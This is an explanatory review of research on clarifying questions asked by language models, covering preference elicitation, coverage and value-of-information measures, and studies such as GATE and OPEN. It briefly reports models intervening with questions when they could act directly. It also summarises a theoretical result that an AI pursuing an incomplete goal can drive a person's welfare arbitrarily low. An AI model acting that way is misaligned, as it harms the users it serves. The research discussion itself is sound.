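# Do clarifying questions written by language models cover the preferences that matter?

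## What does it mean for a model's questions to cover what matters?

A clarifying question is one that a system asks its user before acting, because the request leaves out something the system needs to know. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can ask such questions when they plan a trip, search a database or recommend a product. These questions are often needed because people rarely spell out everything they want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree. The request does not specify the kind of tree, the robot's colour or whether the robot is reading a book. The model guesses any of these details that the user does not provide.

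Computer scientists call finding out what a person wants by asking *preference elicitation*, and they describe it as a loop (Boutilier 2009). The system starts with an incomplete request, asks a question, and uses the answer to revise its estimate of the user's preferences. Then it either asks again or makes a decision, such as a recommendation or a plan. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier 2002) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The user's preferences are hidden from the system and stay the same throughout the conversation. A question changes only the system's estimate of them, and answering it takes time and thought. A decision ends the loop, and how good it is depends on what the user really prefers. At every turn, the system has to weigh asking another question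 against deciding now.

The system seldom needs to learn all of a person's preferences. As Boutilier pointed out, the best decision usually depends on only some of them, and good elicitation means finding those.

### A restaurant for Friday evening

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a restaurant for Friday evening and says nothing more. Four restaurants have a free table. Two serve only vegetarian food, and two serve mostly meat. In each pair, one restaurant is quiet and the other is lively. All four cost about the same, are equally close, and play the same background music.

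An *attribute* is a way in which options or answers can differ that a user may have a preference about, such as noise level, diet or music. A *preference profile* consists of a user's preferred value for each attribute and how much each attribute matters to them. For example, a user might want vegetarian food above all, and also prefer a quiet room and jazz.

The *candidate preferences* are the profiles the user could still have, given the information the chatbot has so far. If the user might want quiet or bustle, vegetarian food or meat, and might like either jazz or pop best, there are eight candidates. The answer "vegetarian" rules out four of them.

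Noise level and diet are *distinguishing attributes* because the candidates differ on them and their values change which restaurant is best. Favourite music is an *incidental attribute* because the candidates differ on it just as much, but it does not change which restaurant is best. Asking about music would therefore not help to choose a restaurant, even though the question would sound natural and the answer would be informative about the person. A set of questions has full *coverage* when it asks about every distinguishing attribute, so a chatbot that asks about diet and music has covered one of the two distinguishing attributes.

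Whether an attribute is distinguishing depends on the available options. If both lively restaurants close for the night, noise level becomes incidental, although the user cares about it as much as before. It also depends on what the system already knows. Suppose that only the lively vegetarian restaurant closes. If the system knows that the user doesn't eat meat, only one restaurant is left, and it has no need to ask about noise. If it knows that the user eats meat, the answer still determines which restaurant to choose. *AskWise* (2026), a paper on database queries, gives an even clearer example. A user wants the total value of some orders, and one pending order has no recorded amount. Once the user says that only completed orders count, the missing amount no longer affects the total.

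A fact can also start to matter only once other facts are known. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transport-planning task in which a 25-minute limit on each ride did not change the best plan when it was the only new fact, but did once the day's other facts were included. A system that judged each question separately, and only once at the start, would have dropped the question about this limit. Like much of the research in this area, the task involves facts about a job rather than anyone's tastes.

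Distinguishing attributes also differ in how much they matter. Boutilier acknowledged that information can be relevant but not worth the effort of getting it. If one of the two quiet restaurants were a minute nearer than the other, a preference for a short walk could decide a very close choice, but most people would rather not discuss it.

### Where the attributes come from

The loop is much older than language models. What has changed is who draws up the list of attributes.

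Market researchers have used *conjoint analysis* since around 1970 to learn how buyers trade one feature of a product against another. They first fix a list of attributes and the possible values of each, using focus groups, long interviews and the company's own knowledge. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, including the annual price, the cash rebate and admission to airport clubs. The values combine into 186,624 different cards. The researchers used a statistical design to cut these to 64, and each respondent judged only eight. An analyst can use such judgments to estimate how much each value of each attribute is worth to buyers. The method needs few judgments from each person, but it covers only the attributes on the list. The interest rate was not among the 12, so the study could not identify customers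 who cared about it most.

Helter and Boehler (2016), in *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, reviewed 86 health studies that used or proposed ways of choosing attributes for these experiments, a related method in which people choose between hypothetical alternatives. They repeat a warning from earlier work that the results can be biased or even useless if an important attribute is missing. They then drew up a list for one topic, programmes against alcohol misuse, in two ways. Interviews and focus groups led to nine attributes. A literature search, whose results experts and focus-group members commented on and ranked, led to six. Five attributes appeared on both lists. Divorce and financial difficulties came up only in the first, and the number of friends only in the second. Specialists following an explicit procedure did not arrive at one agreed list, so it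 would be odd to expect a chatbot to do so in the course of a conversation.

Decision analysis, which helps people and firms make hard choices, likewise starts from a list of objectives or possible outcomes, usually drawn up with an analyst's help. The closest method in machine learning is *active learning*. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes its central idea as letting the program choose the data it learns from. For example, the program may choose which news articles a reader should mark as interesting or dull, usually from a pool that somebody assembled beforehand. Methods that update probabilities after each answer also typically assume that the relevant features are known in advance, as Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*.

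A language model can write any question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) saw this as a way to combine the advantages of active learning and written instructions. Active learning responds to what the user has said so far, but it only lets the user label examples. A written instruction can contain anything, but the user has to foresee everything that might matter. A model that converses freely has neither limit. The model also chooses which attributes to ask about, a job that focus groups and analysts used to do. In most systems, it does so without first producing a list that anyone could check for gaps.

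This step is explicit in the system that Handa and colleagues built. A language model first proposes ten features of news articles that a reader might care about. A calculation then selects the most informative comparisons among those ten, but it cannot add a feature that the model left out.

### Four ways for the questions to fail

The simplest failure is not asking. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) calls clarifying behaviour scarce in practice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, cite earlier work in which language models made far fewer of the small checks people use to confirm that they have understood each other, but add that assistants increasingly do ask. Not asking is a failure only if the answer could have changed the decision. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, imagine a group choosing an apartment with one preference unsettled. If the same apartment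 is best either way, the system should recommend it without asking. In their tests, two strong models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet, mostly erred by intervening when they could have acted straight away, so a shortage of questions is not the whole problem.

A system can also ask about something incidental, such as favourite music. Such questions can be hard to tell from good ones by their wording. Tang and colleagues pair facts that change the best plan with facts of the same form that do not. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not. Only someone who has worked through the plan can tell which deadline to ask about. Other questions do not ask about any specific attribute. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user wants a figure from a company's accounts, and the table covers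 two years. One model asks for more context, receives only a rewording of the request and returns a wrong number. Another asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

Asking the same thing twice uses up the user's patience without narrowing the candidates, even if the wording changes. "Do you like a lively atmosphere?" and "Do you want to be able to talk easily?" ask about the same attribute, but would count as two questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, found that a model repeated itself less when its record of the user included the earlier questions as well as the answers. *CLAIM* (2026) labels each question by the kind of information it seeks and steers later questions away from labels already used.

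A model can also leave out a question that matters. The chatbot asks about diet, and perhaps about price and the time of the booking, but not about noise level. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) documents this failure in database queries. A request for the districts with the most withdrawals can mean the largest number of withdrawals or the largest sum of money. In the kind of case the paper describes, the model asks sensible questions, such as how to handle ties or missing values, and receives correct answers, but it does not ask which quantity to rank by. It assumes one reading and returns a result that may be wrong.

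An omitted question is the hardest of the four failures to notice, because the finished answer shows no sign of it. A user can immediately recognise a pointless or repeated question, but when a question is missing, the user sees an ordinary recommendation that agrees with everything they said. The diner discovers the noise on arriving at the restaurant. Someone who reads a ranking of districts may never discover the omission, since, as Hu and colleagues note, a system that returns only the answer does not show which choices the model filled in.

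The system also cannot count on users to supply what its questions leave out. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down what mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The 62 students whose forms were usable listed 7.4 objectives on average. When shown a prepared list of 28, they ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant to them, including 7.6 that they had not listed themselves. About 71 percent had overlooked at least one of their own five most important objectives. The students recognized what mattered to them once they saw it written down, which is a good argument for asking questions and a reason to worry about what the questions omit.

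Answering clarifying questions may make users less watchful. In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng and colleagues found that those who had answered such questions spent less time examining the assistant's reply and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it contained a planted mistake. The mistakes violated written requirements that participants had in front of them. Users have even less to check the reply against when a preference was never asked about.

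### Users whom the system cannot tell apart

The questions a model fails to ask matter to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Suppose two vegetarians ask a chatbot for a restaurant, and one wants a quiet evening while the other wants a crowd. If the chatbot asks only about diet, both give the same answers, so it has no grounds for recommending different restaurants, however well it interprets those answers. If it recommends the same restaurant to both, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

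One of the users may mention the noise unprompted, or the system may infer the preference from something else it has learned, since preferences tend to go together. Park and colleagues analysed such inference in a simplified model. Each user has a list of yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite typical preferences. On any given point, each person differs from their group with a fixed probability below one half. The best policy for the average user is to infer the person's group from their answers and fill in the rest with that group's typical preferences. This policy is wrong about every unasked preference on which the person differs from the group, so its errors fall mainly on people with unusual preferences. Asking more questions reduces this disparity.

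The same model also provides a reason not to ask about everything, because each question takes some effort to answer. Under some conditions, the best number of questions for the average user is zero. If hardly anyone in town wants a noisy restaurant, a chatbot may do well to assume the user wants a quiet one without asking. But that decision requires considering noise level and having some idea of how tastes vary, so a system that fails to ask because it never considered noise level hasn't made the same decision.

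Omitting a preference can do more harm when the system can change more. If a system is only choosing among four restaurants, the worst result might be a dinner somewhere too loud. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed a theoretical model of a more powerful system, in which a person values many attributes of the world, the system's goal includes only some of them, and resources are limited. They derived conditions under which pursuing the incomplete goal indefinitely drives the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low. They also showed that the outcome can improve if the person can revise the goal along the way. A clarifying question gives the person a chance to do this, but only if it raises an attribute the goal left out.

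## How are coverage and informativeness measured?

Researchers assess a set of questions either by counting the attributes it addresses or by calculating how much the answers would help. Counting is simpler, but someone has to know which attributes are distinguishing. Calculating requires a probability for each candidate preference profile and, for some measures, a score for how good each possible decision would be for each user.

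### Counting attributes

Three ratios describe a set of questions:

- Coverage = distinguishing attributes asked about ÷ all distinguishing attributes
- Precision = questions about a distinguishing attribute ÷ all questions
- Redundancy = questions about an attribute already asked about ÷ all questions

Coverage, which many papers call recall, is low when the questions leave out something that matters. Precision is low when many questions concern incidental attributes, and redundancy is high when questions repeat one another. Suppose the restaurant chatbot asks whether the user likes a lively atmosphere, whether they want to be able to talk easily, and what music they like. Coverage is 1/2, because the chatbot asked about noise but not diet. Precision is 2/3, because two of the three questions concern noise, and redundancy is 1/3, because the second question repeats the first.

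A system can score perfectly on one ratio and badly on another. *AskWise* compared ways of asking on 120 sales queries, each with four unsettled choices about the user's meaning or the data. Asking about all four always led to the right answer, but 79 percent of the questions did not affect it. A program that never asked was wrong in 580 of 1,920 runs. Programs that asked only when a reply could still change the result were always right and asked fewer than one question per run on average.

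Coverage figures from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues pool the unsettled choices from all failed queries, while Tang and colleagues calculate a share for each task and average the shares. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) defines coverage more strictly, as the share of conversations in which the model obtained every item on a list before answering. If a model obtains three of four items in one conversation and all four in another, its coverage is 88 percent by either of the first two methods and 50 percent by the third.

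The redundancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model asks an unnecessary question after it has obtained every item. A model that seldom obtains every item therefore has a low rate, however many unnecessary questions it asks along the way. In the main test, GPT-4.1 obtained every item in only 12 percent of conversations, and its redundancy rate was zero.

### Information in bits

The ratios treat all distinguishing attributes alike. A more detailed approach is to measure how uncertain the system is before and after a question. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

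H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

Here p(u) is the probability that the user has preference profile u, and the sum runs over all candidate profiles. Entropy is roughly the number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to identify the right profile. If noise, diet and music are independent and each preference is as likely as its opposite, eight profiles are equally likely and the entropy is 3 bits.

The *expected information gain* of a question q is the average amount by which its answer reduces entropy:

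EIG(q) = H − Σ p(a) H(a)

Here, p(a) is the probability of answer a, and H(a) is the entropy that remains after it. The formula averages over the answers because the system has to choose the question before it knows the reply. Either answer to the question about noise leaves four equally likely users, or 2 bits of entropy, so the question provides 1 bit of information.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes a question as a way of dividing the possible solutions into groups, one for each answer. If all the solutions are equally likely, the best yes/no question divides them in half. Kobalczyk and colleagues assumed equal likelihood because a model's own probabilities may not match what a particular user wants. If some solutions are much likelier than others, dividing them into equal numbers is no longer best. Questions with more possible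 answers can provide more information, up to log₂ n bits for n answers. In the extreme case, the system would list every solution and ask the user to pick one, which Kobalczyk and colleagues consider neither natural nor user-friendly.

The trouble with counting bits about the user is that some of them have no bearing on the decision. In the restaurant example, the four restaurants match the four combinations of noise and diet, so each is the best choice for two of the eight users:

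| Questions | Bits about the user | Bits about the best restaurant | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Music | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Noise and music | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Noise and diet | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A question about music gives as much information about the user as a question about noise, and asking about noise and music gives as much as asking about noise and diet. The differences appear only in the last two columns. Readers of a paper on informative questions should therefore check what the information is about.

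The system built by Handa and colleagues measures uncertainty about how much weight a reader gives to each of ten features of news articles. A question can score well on this measure even if the feature it asks about makes no difference to the choice between the available articles. *CLAIM* instead measures uncertainty in the answers. Several language models respond to the same request, and a program groups the responses by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. *CLAIM* repeats this process after a simulated reply to the clarifying question, and the drop in entropy is the question's gain. If the request were for restaurant recommendations, a question about music would have no gain if the models recommended the same restaurants after the reply.

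But this measures how much the models disagree, and they can all make the same unfounded assumption. If they all assume that the user wants a quiet room, the entropy is zero even though many users would prefer a lively one. The *CLAIM* paper acknowledges that consistent answers can still lack essential information, and its system uses a separate model to judge whether the request is complete.

### What an answer is worth

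Even information about the best option leaves out how much a mistake would cost. *Value of information*, a measure from decision theory, includes the cost. Let U(d, u) be how good decision d is for user u. The best the system can expect if it decides now is

V = max over d of Σ p(u) U(d, u)

and the value of asking question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(a) V(a) − V

where V(a) is the best it can expect after hearing answer a. In words, the value of a question is the average improvement in the decision. If the right restaurant is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, asking about noise is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and asking about music is worth nothing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, then subtract a cost for the user's time and effort, and their system asks only if the result is positive.

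A question about a rare preference can be valuable even if its answer is expected to provide little information. Suppose a host is planning dinner for a guest, and there is a 5 percent chance that the guest has a serious allergy. The entropy is only 0.286 bits. The ordinary dish would do 1,000 units of harm to an allergic guest, and a safe but duller dish would do 10 units of harm to any guest. Without asking, the host does best to serve the safe dish, because the ordinary dish has an expected harm of 50. If the host asks and serves the safe dish only to an allergic guest, the expected harm falls from 10 to 0.5, so the question reduces it by 9.5.

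Now suppose the guest is equally likely to want spicy or mild food, and the wrong choice means a loss of 2. The answer to this question gives one bit of information, over three times as much as the answer about the allergy. But guessing leads to an average loss of only 1, so asking avoids a loss of 1 on average. If each question took the guest effort equal to a loss of 2, the host should ask about the allergy and guess about the spice.

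A question's entropy and value can move in opposite directions. As the chance of an allergy rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, the entropy of the question rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, but its value falls from 9.9 to 5 because the safe dish is more often the right one anyway. Dong and colleagues built a similar contrast into their experiments. A system earned 1 point for identifying an animal out of 100, and 10 points for identifying a disease out of 15. If all the possibilities were equally likely, the entropy would be 6.6 bits for the animal and only 3.9 for the disease, so a rule based on entropy alone would put more effort into the animal.

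*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that expected information gain is the value of information for a system whose only reward is certainty about the user. It also proves the well-known result that, before any penalty for asking, information never has negative value if the same options are available before and after the answer and the system always chooses the best one. This holds because the system can always ignore the answer. Each question therefore needs a penalty, or asking one more would never look like a mistake.

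These calculations depend on which possibilities the system includes. A host who has never considered allergies would serve the ordinary dish, with an expected loss of 50, so asking would reduce the expected loss by 49.5. But the host would calculate the question's value as zero, because the calculation includes no allergic guests. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model propose five possible intentions behind each request and calculated the value of questions from those. If none of the five includes a certain preference, a question about it can appear worthless, so a high calculated value doesn't guarantee that the questions cover the preferences that matter.

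### Why a set has to be judged as a set

Adding up the scores of individual questions can give the wrong total, most simply because answers overlap. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A cloudy sky and a barometer reading both help predict rain, but each is probably worth less to someone who already has the other. The two questions about a lively atmosphere and easy conversation overlap almost completely, so a method that scored each separately would rank both highly and might ask both.

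Answers can also reinforce each other. In Chen and Waggoner's example, temperature and dew point are each weak evidence about rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. In the extreme case, each answer is useless without the other. Suppose two colleagues are each equally likely to travel in the morning or the afternoon, and an assistant should book one car if they travel together and two if they do not. One colleague's answer leaves the odds even, but both answers together determine how many cars to book. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses a case with this structure to show that two observations can provide 0 bits each and 1 bit together. A system that evaluates one question at a time, as Dong and colleagues' does, would assign no value to asking either colleague and would guess.

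The restaurant example has a milder form of this. Asking about noise or diet alone is worth 1/4, but asking about both is worth 3/4. After one answer the chatbot still has to guess between two restaurants, and after the second it no longer has to guess. The effect depends on how the decision is scored. If each matching attribute earned half a point, each question would be worth 1/4 whether it came first or second, and both together would be worth 1/2. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns, even in simple models, because a decision-maker may need several observations before changing course.

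Chen and Waggoner showed that efficient methods for choosing questions can guarantee about 63 percent of the best achievable value if answers have diminishing returns. When answers reinforce each other, no method can guarantee any fixed share of that value in every case without checking an exponentially large number of combinations.

A question's value also depends on the available options. Once both lively restaurants have closed, a question about noise still gives 1 bit of information about the user but is worth nothing. In *AskWise*'s direct test, a choice matters if two remaining possibilities differ only in that choice and lead to different results. The test would pick out both colleagues' travel times, because changing either one alone changes the number of cars.

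Checking only the current data can hide a choice that matters. In the *AskWise* example of the pending order with no recorded amount, the completed orders come to 100 dollars. Database software skips missing values when it adds, so the total is 100 dollars whether or not pending orders count, and asking whether to count them looks unnecessary. If the missing amount turns out to be 50 dollars, the total is 150 dollars with pending orders and 100 without them. When the researchers swapped two values in a column of each test database, 424 of 1,206 pairs of readings gave the same result before the swap and different results after it.

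A question can also become less important as the system learns more. In one of Tang and colleagues' transport tasks, not knowing a vehicle's return deadline could make even the safest plan about 35 percent worse than the best one. Once the other facts were known, the difference was less than 1 percent. A list that gives each attribute a single weight can therefore become wrong after two answers.

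### What researchers compare the questions with

All these measures require knowledge of what the user wants or which decision is right. Researchers seldom have this, so they use substitutes.

A common method is to compare the model's questions with a hidden list of missing details. Researchers take a complete request, delete some details and check whether the model asks for them. A simulated user reveals the deleted details when asked. This measures coverage directly, but a detail is on the list because it was deleted, which does not prove that it would change the answer. In AskBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, a language model both deletes the details and writes the list of what matters. One list, for a question about a patient with chest pain, contains the patient's age, history of diabetes and high blood pressure, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the heart trace.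 A doctor might reach the same diagnosis without some of these. In an audit of 50 such requests, 45 of the lists were complete, but some of the deleted details were not strictly decisive.

Checks by people do not always establish whether each missing detail matters. For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people compared 100 vague requests with the complete versions, and each thought that at least 96 percent of the vague requests called for a clarifying question. That is good evidence that the model should ask something, but not that every missing detail matters. Lists can also omit details that matter, and a useful question about one of those earns no credit.

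A judge, often another language model, also has to decide whether a question addresses an item on the list. Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same 50 conversations. Any two models agreed in 96 to 98 percent of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but their scores for the items covered during the conversation matched in only 60 to 80 percent. Coverage figures of this kind are therefore less dependable than accuracy figures from the same benchmark. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models can uncover personal preferences, with language models as both the user and the judge, so a misunderstanding they share could go unnoticed.

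Some researchers score the result against the user's hidden preferences instead of scoring the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a simulated kitchen in which these preferences include non-dairy milk and drinks served first. The score is the fraction of preferences satisfied. This measures whether the user got what they wanted, but an assistant can satisfy a preference by luck, and a trivial preference counts as much as an important one.

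With a reference solution, no separate list is needed. Hu and colleagues compare a model's questions with the benchmark's own program for each database query, which they treat as what the user meant. The model should ask about any choice that the program makes and the request leaves open. The questions are then about details that a working answer needs, but another user might have wanted a different choice from the program's. This definition is also broader than that of a distinguishing attribute, because a choice counts if it would change the result on some possible data with the same layout, even if it doesn't change the result on the data at hand.

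Tang and colleagues come closer by using optimization software to calculate whether each missing fact changes the best plan. Their method works for delivery routes and staff schedules, where the goal and constraints can be written down exactly, but nobody has such a formula for a person's taste in news articles.

When the preferences are tastes, researchers can test how well a system predicts people's choices. Participants in Handa and colleagues' study answered questions about their reading preferences, then chose between two real articles in each of 15 pairs. The researchers measured how many of these choices a program could predict from the answers, and gave more credit for improvements early in the conversation. Dong and colleagues used a similar test with flights. Their system saw five of a user's earlier choices, could ask questions, and then predicted which of three new flights the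 user would prefer.

Testing with held-out choices of this kind does not require anyone to list what matters, which is an advantage when the subject is taste. But the score depends on the program that makes the predictions as well as on the questions. Handa and colleagues found that, with the same questions and answers, their statistical model predicted people's choices better than a language model did, so good questions can get a poor score if the system uses the answers badly. The score also depends on the test items. If none of the 15 pairs differed in length, asking how long an article should be would not raise the score, even if length mattered a great deal to the reader.

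Final task success is the broadest test and the closest to what users care about. Dong and colleagues shortened shopping requests, for example from a red Adidas T-shirt in medium to a T-shirt, and had GPT-4o score the purchase against the original product. But success depends on everything the system does, not only on its questions. A system that asks nothing will sometimes guess right, as the restaurant chatbot does a quarter of the time, and one that asks well may still fail at the search. Tang and colleagues separate the effect of asking from the rest by running each task again with all the facts supplied at the start.

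Feedback also makes it harder to measure how well a model asked questions. In one study, a plan's loss ran from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that could not be carried out. Three of the models had average losses between 0.60 and 0.82 on their first plans. After a simulated user rejected faulty plans and the models revised them, the losses were between 0.42 and 0.45. Judged only by their final plans, the three would seem to have asked about equally well.

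The remaining approach is to have a person or a model rate the questions. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) used one language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ask the questions, play the user and judge the conversation. The judge rated completeness from 1 to 5 and took off a point for each omission, regardless of its importance. Model ratings are cheap, but model judges have known biases, including a preference for longer text, and a judge may overlook the same things as the model it is rating.

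Scores from model judges can also fall in a narrow range, which makes it hard to tell good questions from bad ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a model score answers to ambiguous questions from 0 to 1. It gave 0.995 to reference answers copied word for word, but only about 0.62 to answers from models that had seen the reference and reworded it. Models that answered without asking anything scored between 0.50 and 0.56, so knowing what the user meant raised scores by only about a tenth of the scale. The model's judgments of answer quality agreed with people's in 41 of 57 cases.

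Users can rate how completely they feel the questions captured their preferences, which measures *perceived coverage*. They are the best judges of whether a question was irrelevant or tiresome, but they can only notice that a preference is missing if they have it in mind. Like the business students in Bond and colleagues' study, a satisfied user may have overlooked something important that nobody asked about.

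## What did the first studies with human users find?

Two early studies had a language model ask people about their preferences, then checked how well the answers predicted what those people chose. Li and colleagues released the first, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, in 2023 and published a conference version with narrower claims in 2025. Handa and colleagues, including all four researchers from the first study, released the second in 2024. Participants in both studies also rated how completely the questions had captured their preferences, so perceived coverage can be compared with prediction quality. GPT-4 wrote the questions in both studies. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so the results about what a model can do are best read as history.

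### How GATE asks

Li and colleagues call their approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. GPT-4 receives a short description of the subject and the conversation so far, and writes the next question. The researchers tried three kinds of question, and each participant saw only one kind. Some participants gave a verdict on examples GPT-4 invented, for instance whether they would read an article about fusion cuisine. Others answered yes/no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health and wellness. The rest answered open-ended questions, such as what they do in their free time and why.

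Participants could answer at any length, so even a yes/no question could bring out details it didn't mention. When GPT-4 asked one person whether email addresses should have a length limit, they specified 128 characters for each of the two parts.

GPT-4 had instructions to write the most informative question it could, to address aspects that earlier questions had not, and to keep each question small. For news articles, the instructions also included favoring breadth over depth and not treating any answer as complete. But nothing enforced the instruction on breadth. GPT-4 did not list attributes before writing questions, and no program calculated how informative a question would be.

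Li and colleagues first let people and the model converse freely. The model sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent, or lost track of the task by following the person's latest remark. Restricting the model to one kind of question reduced these problems.

### Three subjects and 388 people

The study covered three subjects:

| Subject | What participants judged | Test items | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
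| Online articles | Whether they would like to read the article | 16 | 183 |
| Stealing a loaf of bread | Whether it would be morally acceptable in the situation described | 28 | 121 |
| Email addresses | Whether the text looked like a well-formed address | 54 | 84 |

Only the articles are a matter of taste in the everyday sense. The bread scenarios concern moral values. The 2023 version presented the email task as collecting software requirements, while the 2025 version presents it as finding out what a person believes about a technical format. Participants were giving their intuitions about which strings of text look like addresses, so the email results are weak evidence about tastes.

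Each group had between 19 and 31 people. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and some of those in the email task were computer science students. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others, for comparison, spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two more groups judged real articles from a collection of 160,000. One group saw articles picked at random, and the other saw a more varied selection from a program that sorted the articles into 15 clusters and took one from each in turn.

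Every participant then answered yes or no to the test items. GPT-4 read what the participant had said or written and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each item. Its score was the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 estimated an 80 percent chance of yes, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

For each minute of the conversation, Li and colleagues measured how much this score had improved on GPT-4's guesses before any interaction. They then rated each method by the area under the resulting curve. Suppose one method improves the score by 0.1 in the first minute and then adds nothing, while another reaches the same improvement only in the fifth. Both end with the same score, but the first has a much larger area. This is a sensible way to account for people's time, but a question that uncovers a missing preference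 near the end adds little to the area.

### What GATE achieved

GATE did best on articles, where answers to its open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than participants' own paragraphs or either way of labelling real articles.

Open-ended questions also did significantly better than participants' own descriptions in the email task, but those descriptions were a weak baseline. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse after it read them than before, though this may have been chance. Some participants had also written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Compared with having no information, only GPT-4's invented examples produced a significant improvement in this task, and open-ended questions did not.

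In the bread scenarios, all three kinds of question did significantly better than no information, but none did significantly better than a paragraph the participant wrote. Each group had about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

The 2023 and 2025 versions describe the same 388 participants but make different claims. In 2023, Li and colleagues concluded that their methods outperform existing ones based on written prompts and labelled examples. They reported that GATE improved on users' own prompts in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted, and that yes/no questions did so on every subject. They acknowledged that the advantage in moral reasoning was not statistically significant, but their general conclusion did not reflect this. The 2025 abstract, which is better supported, gives the results by subject, with a match in moral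 reasoning and significant gains in the other two.

The later version also emphasizes open-ended questions rather than yes/no questions. Neither version establishes which kind is best, because the significance tests compared each kind with the alternatives to GATE, not with the other two kinds.

Much of GATE's advantage was speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the predictions after the full five minutes, GATE generally still did better, but the differences were often not significant. Its scores rose quickly and then levelled off, and the researchers suggested that further questions might not be worth the time. They would be right if GPT-4 had already asked about everything that mattered. But the experiment does not show whether scores levelled off for that reason, because GPT-4's questions kept returning to the same few attributes, or because it could not use the later answers.

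Li and colleagues repeated part of the article task with Mixtral, a model whose weights anyone could download, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4 on average. But Mixtral tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned, even though it had received the same instructions about breadth as GPT-4. One participant's first answer was about post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten questions later, Mixtral was still asking about it, and the participant asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, for example in a post-apocalyptic scenario. The similar average scores therefore do not show that the two models' questions covered the same topics.

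The model that makes the predictions can also misinterpret a good answer. When asked whether an email address should contain a period after the @ sign, one participant said no, then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4o, a later model that Li and colleagues tried as the predictor, predicted from the first answer that the person would reject this address, while GPT-4 did not. The researchers describe the answer as noisy, but a person can consistently believe that a period is allowed but not required. With GPT-4o making the predictions, open-ended questions kept their advantage on articles but did less well on email addresses.

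Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They also rated how much the chatbot had raised issues they had not considered, and these ratings were higher for the bread and email tasks than for articles, which Li and colleagues attribute to the trickier cases in those two tasks. The ratings are encouraging, but nobody checked whether the new issues affected anyone's choices. The proportion of people who said yes to each test item was similar whether they had answered questions or written a paragraph, although this comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

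Li and colleagues also had language models play the users, giving each one a short character description. The methods that worked better with simulated users generally also worked better with people in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the moral reasoning task. Simulated users therefore seem to be a poor guide to how well methods work on questions about values, at least with models of that period.

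### How OPEN chooses a question

In GATE, the language model chooses the most informative question. OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), a system by Handa and colleagues, uses a calculation to choose it instead. OPEN has six steps.

First, GPT-4 listed ten topics that might affect which news articles a person chooses, ordered by how likely they were to interest people. Its instructions were to omit topics on which a reader's preference would be obvious, in effect a request for attributes on which the candidate preferences differ. Participants saw politics, technology, health, business, sports, arts, travel, food, science and education, each with a slightly longer label.

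Second, the system sets a starting estimate of each reader's weight for each topic, which is positive if the topic attracts them and negative if it puts them off. It treats each weight as probably near zero, but allows more variation for topics that GPT-4 ranked higher. A question about a topic will look uninformative if the system allows for little variation between readers on it, so GPT-4's initial ranking influences what the system asks as well as what is on the list.

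Third, the system looks for the best comparison. Each option is an imaginary article that combines two of the ten topics. There are 45 such combinations, and 990 ways to pair two different ones. The probability that a reader chooses article A over article B is

P(A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

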